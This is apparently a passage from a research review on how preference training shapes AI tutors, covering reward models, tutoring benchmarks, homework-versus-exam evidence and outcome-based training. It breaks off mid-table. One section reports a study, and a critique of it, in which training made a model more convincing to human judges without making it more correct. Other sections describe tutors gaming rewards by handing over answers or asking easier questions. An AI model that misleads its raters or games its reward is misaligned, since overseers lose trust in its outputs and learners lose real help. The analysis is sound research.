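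Users also favoured plans with fewer, shorter steps and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Together with readability and variety of wording, these features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences. They explained 37% of the variation in the models' preferences in mathematics and 58% in trivia, but almost none of the variation in usefulness. This fits the idea that a reward model picks up the raters' shortcuts and relies on them more heavily than the raters do. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because averaging the verdicts of seven models removes noise, while each pair of plans had only about ten human votes.

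Balepur and colleagues conclude that reward models predict what people prefer better than what helps them. This holds for all six models in trivia, where they matched users' choices in 60% to 66% of pairs of plans, but for only two of the six in mathematics. When a GPT-4o agent followed the plans in place of a person, all six models did worse than chance, picking the plan that helped the agent only 35% to 43% of the time. Reward models can therefore score the less helpful plan higher for at least one kind of user.

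The study measured how well people solved problems with a plan, but didn't test whether they could later solve similar problems without one. A plan that gets someone to the answer quickly may spare them the thinking they would need for the next problem. The results show that people are poor judges of what helps them within three minutes. Help that works a week later is probably harder to recognise, but the study has no data on that.

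### The assistance dilemma

A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck, without doing the student's work. Koedinger and Aleven named this trade-off the assistance dilemma in 2007. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* that language models tend to help too much, partly because preference training usually rewards one reply at a time.

Suppose a tutor responds to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 by asking what the student gets after multiplying out the bracket. A student who writes 3x − 12 can probably carry on alone. One who writes 3x − 4 has multiplied only the first term, and the tutor now knows what to explain. The question was worth asking in both cases, but no one can see its value until the student replies.

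A rater who sees only the tutor's first message has to judge it without the student's reply. Suppose the rater scores each message from 0 to 10 by how far it advances the problem. A first message that gives the full solution gets 10, and one that asks a question gets 2. The explanation that follows the student's mistake might get 9, but the question that made it possible gets no credit for that. A model trained on these scores learns to skip the question, even if the whole exchange would have taught the student more.

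This is a case of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier action led to a later result. Rating whole conversations, as Google's educators did when they compared models as tutors, would ease the problem. Someone who reads the whole conversation can see that the question exposed a mistake, but not whether the student still avoids that mistake a week later.

Besides ratings, another possible cause is the text models learn from before any rating, which Macina and colleagues point out contains many questions followed directly by answers. They do not measure how much each cause contributes. Human tutors also tell students a lot. In one collection of real tutoring conversations that Macina and colleagues used, telling answers and solving the problem jointly made up about 29% of the tutors' moves.

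### Models that solve better than they teach

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight models' skill at solving problems carried over to teaching in *MathTutorBench*. If it did, developers could simply train for correct answers. They measured how many school mathematics problems each model solved, then had it reply to students who had made a mistake.

To score the replies, the researchers trained a small reward model on pairs in which one reply followed good teaching practice more closely, for example by asking a guiding question instead of giving the answer. On 482 test pairs, it scored an expert teacher's reply above a novice's 84% of the time. The table shows how often the reward model scored a language model's reply above a human teacher's, first when the language model had a short instruction to be a caring, experienced teacher, and then when it had a detailed prompt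 that listed good teaching practices.

| Model | Problems solved | Beat the teacher, short prompt | Beat the teacher, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |

Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers optimised for mathematical reasoning, solved far more problems than the small Llama model but almost never beat the teacher. SocraticLM, a version of Qwen2.5-Math retrained for tutoring, gained 33 points on teaching and lost 15 on solving.

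Macina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, which fits that pair of models. Across all eight models, though, the solving and teaching scores have a correlation of about −0.06, so a model's solving score is almost no help in predicting its teaching score. LearnLM, which Google trained partly on material written by teachers, had the best solving score and, with the short prompt, tied for the best teaching score, so a developer who works on both skills can apparently build a model that is good at both.

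These models are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) evaluated models on mathematics up to the eighth grade and found that the leading ones excel at tasks with checkable answers but struggle to apply teaching principles such as setting a suitable challenge.

The divergence doesn't show that ratings cause poor teaching, because a model trained to reach correct answers can teach badly even if no rater preferred smooth prose. The MathTutorBench team ran a more telling test on two general-purpose reward models, from the InternLM2 and Skywork families, which also supplied two of the six reward models in Balepur's study. Both had done well on a standard benchmark of chat preferences, but they scored expert teachers' replies above novices' only slightly more often than chance would predict.

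The novices in that test tended to correct the mistake by giving the answer, while the experts gave hints or asked questions. If the reward models had learned to strongly favor complete answers, they should have done worse than chance. The result suggests that general preference scores barely reflect teaching method, at least in replies this short, and it counts against the idea that they systematically rate good teaching lower. However, both scores are ratings of pedagogical quality, so they don't show which replies students learned from.

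### Approval without improvement

The best-known evidence that training can raise approval without raising quality comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), though later work has weakened it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

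After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points. For the story questions, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points, depending on the reward model. Correctness barely changed. In the case where approval rose by 9.4 points, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points. In that same case, people accepted 70% of wrong answers after training, up from 47% before.

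In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut off each story after 482 tokens (word fragments), though the stories average about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the part the model was given. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

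Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer Llama model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, about the 50% expected from guessing, to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They report that the original study's first author defended leaving out the full stories by saying that judges in earlier work had not had the full text either.

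The 2024 results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. They are still a fair illustration of what happens when the reward model lacks the information needed to settle the question. Training then improves whatever the reward model can detect, which in this case was how persuasive the argument sounded.

Ratings of explanations may leave a reward model in a similar position, because neither the model nor the raters have evidence of what the learner can do later. The comparison isn't exact, because raters can judge a good deal of an explanation's worth from its text. They can spot a wrong step or an undefined term, but they can't tell whether a particular student will do the necessary thinking or just read on.

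### What else shapes a model's teaching?

Besides raw ratings, many laboratories train on written principles, labels for specific qualities, and rewards for answers that a program can check. A reward for correct answers has no bias towards fluency, but it doesn't favour teaching either, as Qwen2.5-Math shows. Balepur's team examined 100 failed attempts with the least useful plans and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly, so checking the plans for errors would not have prevented them.

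Developers can also correct a known bias in the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The same mathematics would apply to handing over answers if developers could reliably detect it. However, mixing several signals does not guarantee that a bias is prevented, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

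A second reply is that preference training sets only a model's default behaviour, which a prompt can change. With the detailed teaching prompt, GPT-4o beat the human teacher 82% of the time, up from half. The other models in the table gained seven points at most. Newer models respond more consistently to prompting. In the 2026 tests by Macina and colleagues, tutors taught simulated students, and another model graded them from 0 to 1.

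| Model | Pressing for rigour, plain prompt / with criteria | Avoiding too much help, plain prompt / with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.40 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.31 / 0.83 | 0.75 / 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.81 |

The second prompt stated the grader's criteria, which may have inflated the results. Even so, these models can clearly teach in a way they don't by default. If preference training has taught them to give too much away, it hasn't removed their ability to give less away.

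This limits the harm mainly where someone writes the prompt. A school or a company that builds a tutor can write one, but a student who opens a general chatbot the night before an exam probably won't. Better tutoring behaviour also doesn't guarantee more learning. In the Turkish trial, the version that gave hints did not raise exam scores.

### Has anyone tested the whole argument?

A direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings and another on learning results, then measure what people learn from each. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models, covering work up to August 2026. Fifteen trained a model specifically for tutoring and ten measured learning in people. Only one tested transfer or delayed retention. The review describes no comparison between training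 on ratings and training on learning results.

Some studies come close to testing this. In the mnemonic study, researchers trained a model on both students' opinions and their learning speed, but no students studied with that model. Other teams have trained tutors on the test results of simulated students. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning chose each student's next practice problem based on signals in their work with an AI tutor. Those students did better on a final exam taken without help than students who got the problems in a fixed order. The trial optimised the order of the problems, not the tutor's explanations, and it had no group whose tutor learned from ratings.

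A proper experiment would also need a third group of students, taught by the starting model. Suppose students of the outcome-trained model scored 0.2 SD higher than students of the ratings-trained model. Training on ratings might have made the model a worse teacher, or it might have left its teaching unchanged while training on outcomes improved the other model's. Researchers would need the scores of the starting model's students to tell which had happened.

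## Can the ratings be improved?

Developers could try to collect better ratings before giving up on them. They could recruit raters who know how to teach, ask raters a more specific question, wait until raters have seen what an answer led to, or find out why the user wanted the answer. Researchers have tried each of these but have seldom tested learners to check the results.

### Teachers as raters

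Someone who teaches a course should judge its explanations better than a hired rater who has never met the students. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech gave this role to teaching assistants in a university probability course. Their feedback system ran in two offerings, the first with 330 students and 15 assistants, and the second with 289 students and 13 assistants.

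When an assistant marked a student's answer, the system offered two drafts of feedback, one from GPT-4o and one from a small Llama model. Accepting one draft counted as preferring it to the other. Editing a draft or writing new feedback counted as preferring the assistant's own text to both. After each assignment, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the Llama model on these choices, with an average of about 1,400 examples. The updated model then wrote drafts for the next assignment.

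Ten current and former members of the course staff then compared the trained model's feedback with GPT-4o's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's feedback in 56.8% of comparisons and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the rest. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of about 0.35 points. They also rated the trained model's feedback more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o's.

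The judges came from the same course staff as the people whose choices trained the model, so the comparison mainly shows that the model had learned the staff's preferences. This was what Woodrow and colleagues intended, since they wanted feedback that matched the course's terminology, rigour and style. They evaluated the feedback using the judgments of staff and model graders, not by whether students did better on later problems.

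GPT-4o also graded the feedback on a rubric, a list of qualities to score separately. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

| | Trained model | GPT-4o | Teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Suggests an improvement | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Positive tone | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Overall | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The trained model had the best overall score, but it scored half as high as the assistants for suggesting improvements. This may matter less because the rubric's designers meant it for wrong answers, and some of the students' answers were right and needed no suggestions. Still, the feedback that staff preferred to GPT-4o's was more positive and less likely to tell students what to do next, which the overall score doesn't show.

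Google's LearnLM Team let teachers and developers define good teaching for themselves in a written instruction at the start of each conversation. The instruction can describe any method, so the model learns to follow teaching instructions in general rather than one approved style. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) recounts that the team had first tried to build a single good tutor. Conversations with contractors posing as students were too noisy to train on, while artificial conversations produced with guidance from education experts worked better. The team later changed its approach, partly because it found ideal tutoring "prohibitively difficult" to define and partly because specially trained models are costly to maintain when the underlying models improve so quickly.

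*LearnLM* reports that experts preferred the resulting model to GPT-4o with an average preference strength of 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 11%, and to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was built from, with 13%. These percentages measure how strongly experts favored LearnLM, not the share of comparisons it won. If they can be roughly added and subtracted, more than half of LearnLM's lead over GPT-4o came from the underlying Gemini model and the rest from training it to teach.

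A teacher who knows the research on self-testing would see value in a hint that a student might find annoying. But the same teacher could also favour hints on principle and pick one for a beginner who needed a worked example. Researchers could repeat the mnemonic study with teachers making the choices and check whether they picked the faster mnemonic more often than students did.

### Asking about teaching

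Some raters may reject the hint because they are following their instructions. Perczel and colleagues write that developers ask annotators for answers that are as complete as possible and take as few turns as possible. Raters who follow those instructions should prefer a full solution to a hint. If this practice is common, part of the gap between ratings and learning comes from the instructions rather than from misjudgement, and developers could reduce it by rewriting the instructions.

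Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when annotators are asked which answer is more helpful, one may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third ready to act on. Averaging their ratings then mixes answers to three different questions. People also make up preferences on the spot, so the researchers recommend asking the same question twice, rewording it, and changing the order of the answers. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

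Ratings of harm probably vary more than ratings of an algebra explanation would. Consistency also can't show that a rater is right about which answers teach, since someone who always picks the smoother answer would pass every consistency check.

Asking raters directly about learning isn't enough either. Students in the mnemonic study chose the memory aid they thought would help them learn best, but their choices poorly predicted what worked.

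According to Adak and colleagues, researchers now score whether a tutor notices a student's mistake, locates it, offers guidance, and gives feedback the student can act on. With a rubric like this, raters can check the text of a reply for each of these things, however well it reads.

Surface features such as length may still affect the scores. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people used a rubric to score feedback from teaching assistants and a language model. Writers of longer feedback tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.50. This could be chance (p = 0.14), since the comparison seems to include only about ten writers. The longer feedback may also have earned higher scores because it was better.

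Developers who want millions of rubric scores need a model to do the scoring, but model judges often give nearly everything top marks, which leaves little to train on. *EduPanel* (2026), which presents a model judge for teaching videos, started with 24 measures and kept ten, after finding that several of the others barely distinguished one good video from another. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) reports a similar problem with learning activities designed by AI. The model judge's scores for the competing systems differed by at most 7% of the scale. Teachers' numerical scores were also inconclusive, but in their written comments the teachers described differences that the scores missed.

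Model judges can also fail when a task calls for real expertise and not just a sense of what reads well. *SLATE* (2026), a test of AI-generated slides for language teaching, cites work by Shankar and colleagues in which model judges diverged from people on such tasks. It therefore adds a measure of what learners gain from the slides as an outside check.

Many developers build systems without that kind of check on people. For example, *DeepTutor* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tutor improved measures of personalised teaching by 10.8% on average, but a model played the student in those tests. Whether such a gain would help a real student depends on how well the scores predict learning.

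### Highly rated explanations that did not help

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested people on explanations that model judges had rated highly. They wanted to teach a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test is one that rules out half of the suspects whatever its result. If a test divides the suspects so that a share *p* falls in the smaller group, the information it is expected to provide, in bits, is

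$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven provides only 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices by this measure, giving full marks for the most informative test available.

The researchers first had a program work out rules from example circuits. Language models then turned the rules into plain English, and three models scored these explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The three judges generally rated them above those a model wrote when asked directly. For a game and a sorting method, they also rated such explanations above handwritten ones that had helped people learn in earlier experiments.

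The researchers read the top quarter of the explanations before choosing any for the trial. For one of the three tasks, other high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the structure of the circuit, so the researchers put correctness ahead of the judges' scores.

The trial had 144 participants, recruited online. All practised on circuits and received feedback on their answers. Forty received no explanation, 62 received the AI-written explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. All participants then chose tests for 15 problems involving circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The same strategy works in all three, so the pipe and list problems measured transfer.

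The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). Ai and colleagues think the AI-written explanations were too long and complex for the task. The experts stated the main rule briefly, while the models wrote longer, more structured text. An explanation can take more effort to understand than the problem takes to solve, and the judges' criteria did not penalise that.

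The evidence for this account comes from an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did best on their first test problem. On circuits, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those with AI-written explanations or none. But the groups averaged fewer than 20 people, and the researchers examined several subgroups, so the true difference is probably smaller. Across all participants, the experts' explanations did not help significantly either.

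The main comparison could also have missed a benefit of up to about 0.4 SD from the AI-written explanations. The judges never scored those explanations against the experts', which served as reference answers. So although the trial shows that an explanation can earn high scores and still make no detectable difference to learners, it doesn't show that model judges prefer explanations that teach less.

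A developer who used the same scores as a training reward would probably get even longer explanations, because depth and detail raise the scores. Adding a criterion for brevity might help, but someone would first have to find out from learners how much explanation a task of a given difficulty needs.

### Rating an answer later

Raters usually judge an answer before they see its results. Suppose an assistant confidently tells a shopper that a cheap laptop will run their video editor. The shopper may rate the answer highly at first, but badly a week later when the editor won't open. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) introduces a way to train on the later kind of rating without waiting a week.

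Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step between the answer and the rating. The researchers simulate what happens after the user receives the answer and show the rater the outcome before asking for a rating. The rest of the training can stay the same. In the laptop example, the rater would see that the editor failed to open and would give the answer a lower rating.

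Liang's team tried this on three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Models trained on hindsight ratings served users' interests significantly better than models trained on immediate ones, and users remained highly satisfied. Some evidence suggested that the improvement carried over to other tasks. The team measured how useful the advice proved, and the tasks involved an AI consultant, not a tutor, so we can't infer from the results whether hindsight ratings improve learning.

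Delaying ratings of learning could weaken the effect of fluency on them. A week after reading an algebra solution, a student no longer has every step fresh in mind. If they try a similar equation before giving a rating, they find out whether they can solve it. Learners in Nelson and Dunlosky's study also judged their own learning more accurately after a delay.

Delaying the ratings may do little by itself, because a student who gets a survey a week later but no equation to solve might just remember how clear the solution felt. Taking a test isn't always enough either. Most of Kornell and Bjork's students still misjudged the two study methods after being tested. To rate an explanation well, students would need to know how they did on the test and which explanation led to that result.

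Students also can't see what would have happened with a different explanation. Suppose hints give students a 60% chance of solving a similar equation a week later, and full solutions give them 50%. Each student learns one topic from hints and another from full solutions, then prefers whichever led to a correct answer. In half the cases, both or neither will have worked. In the rest, students will prefer hints 60% of the time.

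A single student's verdict is unreliable, but the errors even out over many students. With 100 verdicts, a majority would favour hints about 97% of the time. Errors due to fluency don't even out. If 73% of raters prefer the full solution on sight because it reads well, asking more raters only makes developers more confident in the same mistake.

Once the student has taken the test, their preference adds little to the result, and a developer might as well train on the result itself. Simulation would avoid the wait, but the simulator would have to predict what a particular student will remember. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects. If the simulator assumed that people remember whatever they read easily, it would put the fluency bias back into the ratings.

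### When the user only wants the answer

People often have good reason to prefer the full solution. Someone who needs *x* to finish a budget may not want to learn algebra, and a high rating correctly records that the solution did the job.

Anthropic and OpenAI both address this in public documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says Anthropic's model should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The document also counts unrequested lectures and needless caution as failures, and says unhelpful answers have real downsides.

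In the same document, Askell and Carlsmith argue for looking beyond the request, warning that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They accept reliance on the model that the person "would endorse on reflection". They treat the situation differently when someone has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or when the model can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest. For example, if a student mentions an exam on Friday, the model has a reason to offer a hint instead of the full answer.

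OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five core values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which lets its users down, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise points that the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. Mowshowitz objects that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

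Homework is a difficult case because two students may paste in the same equation ten minutes before a deadline and want different things on reflection. One would regret copying the answer, while the other would be glad to have handed something in. Neither can reflect properly without knowing how copying affects their learning, and the students in Turkey who used the plain chatbot gave little sign of knowing that it had lowered their marks. Training a model to give answers that students would endorse on reflection would therefore require better evidence about learning than their ratings provide.

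The model could also give the solution and then suggest a similar equation to try, or ask at the start whether the student wants an answer or some practice. Both leave the choice to the student. Asking may annoy the student, though. Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the things that make a model annoying.

A user's choice between a hint and a solution can reflect a goal, such as finishing quickly, or a belief about how best to learn. Users are entitled to set their own goals, but they can be wrong about methods, as the Harvard physics students were when they thought the lecture had taught them more. A developer can respect a student's wish to get homework done without accepting the student's view of which explanation teaches better.

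### Study modes

AI labs also let users say that they want to learn. Anthropic has offered a Learning Mode, OpenAI a Study Mode, and Google a Guided Learning feature. Perczel and colleagues describe all three as ordinary models that developers prompted to teach differently.

Researchers held dozens of practice conversations with these modes in 2025. The modes often gave away answers, fell back on multiple-choice questions, and missed what the student was studying. When a student was confused, the modes tended to rephrase the problem without finding out why. The researchers suspect that prompts can't fully override habits learned in training.

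Their assessment was informal, and two of the three researchers work for Polygence, a tutoring company that was developing its own model. The modes they tried ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In the 2026 tests by Macina and colleagues, newer models gave away far less of the answer when the prompt stated the criteria for good tutoring.

As an alternative to prompts and ratings, Perczel's team trained a model on transcripts from Polygence's collection of more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring. They tested it in conversations with a second model trained to imitate students. The simulated student did twice the share of the talking that it did with ordinary models, and the conversations had 50% more turns. More talking by students may mean that they are thinking more, but it could also mean that the tutor takes longer to get to the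 point.

Study modes could make ratings easier to interpret. A thumbs-down on a hint in ordinary chat may only mean that the user wanted the answer, whereas in study mode it is more likely to be a complaint about the hint. But students have to switch the mode on, and those who rely most on copied answers may be the least likely to do so.

### One score for different purposes

Combining ratings from people with different goals can make a model worse for some of them even if nobody misjudges anything. Suppose 100 people ask about the algebra problem. Seventy want it solved, and 95% of them prefer the full solution. The other 30 want to learn, and 60% of them prefer the hint. Overall, about 79% prefer the full solution, so a reward model trained without information about people's goals scores it about 1.3 points higher than the hint.

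If the starting model gives hints and full solutions equally often, training with β = 0.5 raises the share of full solutions to 93%. People who want to learn get full solutions as often as everyone else, although most of these learners prefer hints. A reward model trained only on the learners' choices would score the hint 0.4 points higher than the full solution, and the same training would then produce hints 69% of the time.

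In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a separate tutor for each preference. The "direct instruction" tutor explains and demonstrates, while the "interactive guidance" tutor asks questions and lets the student reason. Both run on the same Llama model, with a small set of additional weights for each style.

Each tutor practised with a simulated student that had a hidden preference for that tutor's style. When the student objected, for example by asking for a real question instead of more facts, the researchers gave the objection and a description of the style to a frozen copy of the original model. They then trained the tutor to match the words to which this copy gave high probability with the extra information. Replies that satisfied the student led to no change. The researchers also trained a router, a small classifier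 that reads the conversation after each student reply and picks the tutor to answer next.

In one test, the router adapted quickly when the simulated student changed its preference partway through the lesson without announcing it. The system's replies drew no objection 76.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version given that information in advance. The overall improvement was modest, with a model judge preferring the system's lessons to those of the original Llama model in about 56% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

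Shen and colleagues state that satisfaction among simulated students is not evidence of human learning. Their router could help with the conflict between goals if it learned to distinguish people who want to learn from people who want a task done. In the tutoring tests, however, it responded to the teaching style the student liked. A router that followed the Harvard physics students' ratings would have given them the lecture. A developer could use a router to find out whether a student wants to learn, but would need evidence from tests to choose the student's tutor.

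## Which learning results could a model be trained on instead?

Instead of ratings, developers can train a model on a learning-outcome signal, which measures or estimates what learners can do afterwards. Some of these signals arrive within seconds and others take months. Adak and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. Frequent signals, such as a score for every reply, are easy for a model to learn from, but the model can also easily raise its score without teaching more. Delayed results are closer to real learning but noisy.

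### Success with help at hand

Assisted performance is the easiest signal to collect. A homework app already records which answers are right, so a developer could set the reward to

$$r = \text{share of problems the student gets right while using the model}$$

The simplest way for a model to raise this reward is to supply the answers. The model gets full reward if a student copies *x* = 17, but none if the student works from a hint and makes a mistake.

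*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) shows how much homework performance can diverge from learning. The study uses 30 months of homework and exam records from 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. By June 2025, about 80% of the students said they used generative AI, mostly general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their scores. They measured the change after a student started, then subtracted the change over the same months among students who never used AI. For example, if users' average score fell from 100 to 81 while non-users' rose from 100 to 101, the estimated effect would be −20.

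Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than expected and they spent 19 minutes less on each assignment, so a model rewarded for homework results would have done well. But the students' scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Among students who had started at least two years earlier, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam.

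Homework was a useful signal before AI could do it. Among students who didn't use AI, those with better homework scores also did better in exams. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with better homework did worse in exams. AI users with average homework scores took about 62 minutes per assignment, while those who scored 20% above average took 43. The AI users with the best homework had probably copied the most.

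After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their homework in under 50 minutes, faster than almost all non-users. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time.

The estimated loss is very large, at 1.4 SD, partly because the exam score averages seven to nine subjects, and averages vary less between students than single-subject scores do. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. The plain chatbot in Turkey lowered exam scores by a similar percentage, but that was only about 0.2 SD because scores there were much more spread out.

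AI may not have caused the whole loss. Students chose whether and when to start using it, and reported the date themselves. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes suggests that some students may have turned to AI after a shock that also hurt their schoolwork, such as their parents leaving to work elsewhere. Strömberg and colleagues answer that users and non-users had almost the same exam scores beforehand, and that only five non-users ever lost 20% within six months. But the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of total study time, which seems too little to explain such a loss. The researchers suspect that students also used AI for other schoolwork and learned less in class.

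The study compares using AI with not using it, so developers can't use it to determine which kind of answer teaches best. But it shows that a model trained to raise homework scores could do so while its users learned less.

### Predicting the next answer

A tutor could instead earn a reward when the student is likely to answer the next question correctly. This requires a running estimate of what the student knows, which researchers call knowledge tracing. The classic method, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994, assumes that a student either has or hasn't learned a skill. If *m* is the estimated chance that the student has learned it, the chance of a correct answer is

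$$P(\text{correct}) = m(1-s) + (1-m)g$$

where *s* is the chance of a slip by someone who has the skill, and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *s* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.2. The chance of a correct answer is then 55%. If the student does answer correctly, *m* rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the predicted chance for the next question of the same kind rises to 77%. The full method also allows for learning between questions.

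Knowledge tracing was designed for lists of exercises marked right or wrong. In a tutoring conversation, the evidence of what a student knows is spread through what they write. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model that reads the conversation, estimates the student's mastery of each skill the tutor's question requires, and predicts whether the reply will be correct. When one reply is correct and another is incorrect, the model predicts a higher probability of correctness for the correct one about 76% of the time.

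The researchers collected several possible messages for each point in a conversation, from human tutors and from models of different sizes. They scored each message with

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r$$

where *y* is the predicted chance of a correct reply, *r* is GPT-4o's rating of the message's teaching quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance. They set λ to 0.5. When two messages differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer for direct preference optimisation. The training method was therefore the same as for human ratings, and only the source of the preferences changed.

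One conversation was about a trader who buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student had mistaken the $60 from selling a dozen for profit. GPT-4o explained that the profit on a half dozen is $5 and asked for the total. The trained model asked only what $50 divided by 2 is. Both messages got full marks for teaching quality, but the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.59 for GPT-4o's message and 0.84 for the trained model's. Their combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92, far enough apart to count as a preference.

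The trained model's question is a reasonable next step, and it leaves more of the problem to the student than GPT-4o's message does. But it scored higher because it is easier. A tutor can always raise the predicted chance of a correct reply by asking an easier question, such as having an algebra student add 1 and 1. Scarlatos and colleagues included the quality rating partly to prevent this. They report that the trained model's questions sometimes required only simple arithmetic but were usually harder.

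On test conversations, the average predicted chance of a correct student reply was 0.65 for the trained model, 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained model matched GPT-4o's teaching quality, at 9.4 out of 10. No real students took part in the study. GPT-3.5 played the students in the original conversations, so the predictor's accuracy measures how well it predicts another model's replies.

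Two university students also ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply, and on average they ranked the trained model's messages highest. Their rankings of individual messages barely agreed with the predictor's. The rank correlation was 0.08, which means about 54 pairs in 100 were in the same order. The two students agreed with each other no better. This suggests that people can't easily check such predictions by reading the messages, but it doesn't show which rankings were wrong.

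A student's correct next reply is still assisted performance, because the student has just read the tutor's help. A tutor can't raise its reward by asking easier questions if someone else sets the test.

### Retesting the same problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) train a tutor using a test chosen in advance. Their method, TutorRL, has the tutor discuss a mathematics problem with a simulated student, a language model that usually gets the problem wrong. After the conversation, the simulated student tries the problem again several times, and the share of correct attempts becomes the tutor's reward.

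The reward covers the whole conversation, which eases the credit assignment problem described earlier. The tutor has eight conversations about each problem, and training makes its messages in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

The simulated student can still read the conversation when it retakes the problem. If the tutor has stated the answer, the simulated student only has to copy it. To discourage this, the researchers had model judges check each conversation for giving away the solution and for general helpfulness. The full reward is

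$$r = \text{share correct} - \lambda \times (\text{1 if any judge objects, otherwise 0})$$

Suppose a simulated student answers correctly 90% of the time after the model tells it the answer, and 60% of the time after the model guides it. Without a penalty, the model's reward is 0.9 for telling and 0.6 for guiding. A penalty of λ = 0.5 for telling lowers that reward to 0.4, so guiding gets the higher reward. The penalty has to exceed 0.3 in this example, but the threshold depends on the problem and the simulated student, so developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

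The table shows results on 500 new problems. All the tutors except Google's LearnLM come from the same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Tutor | Rise in share correct (percentage points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29% |
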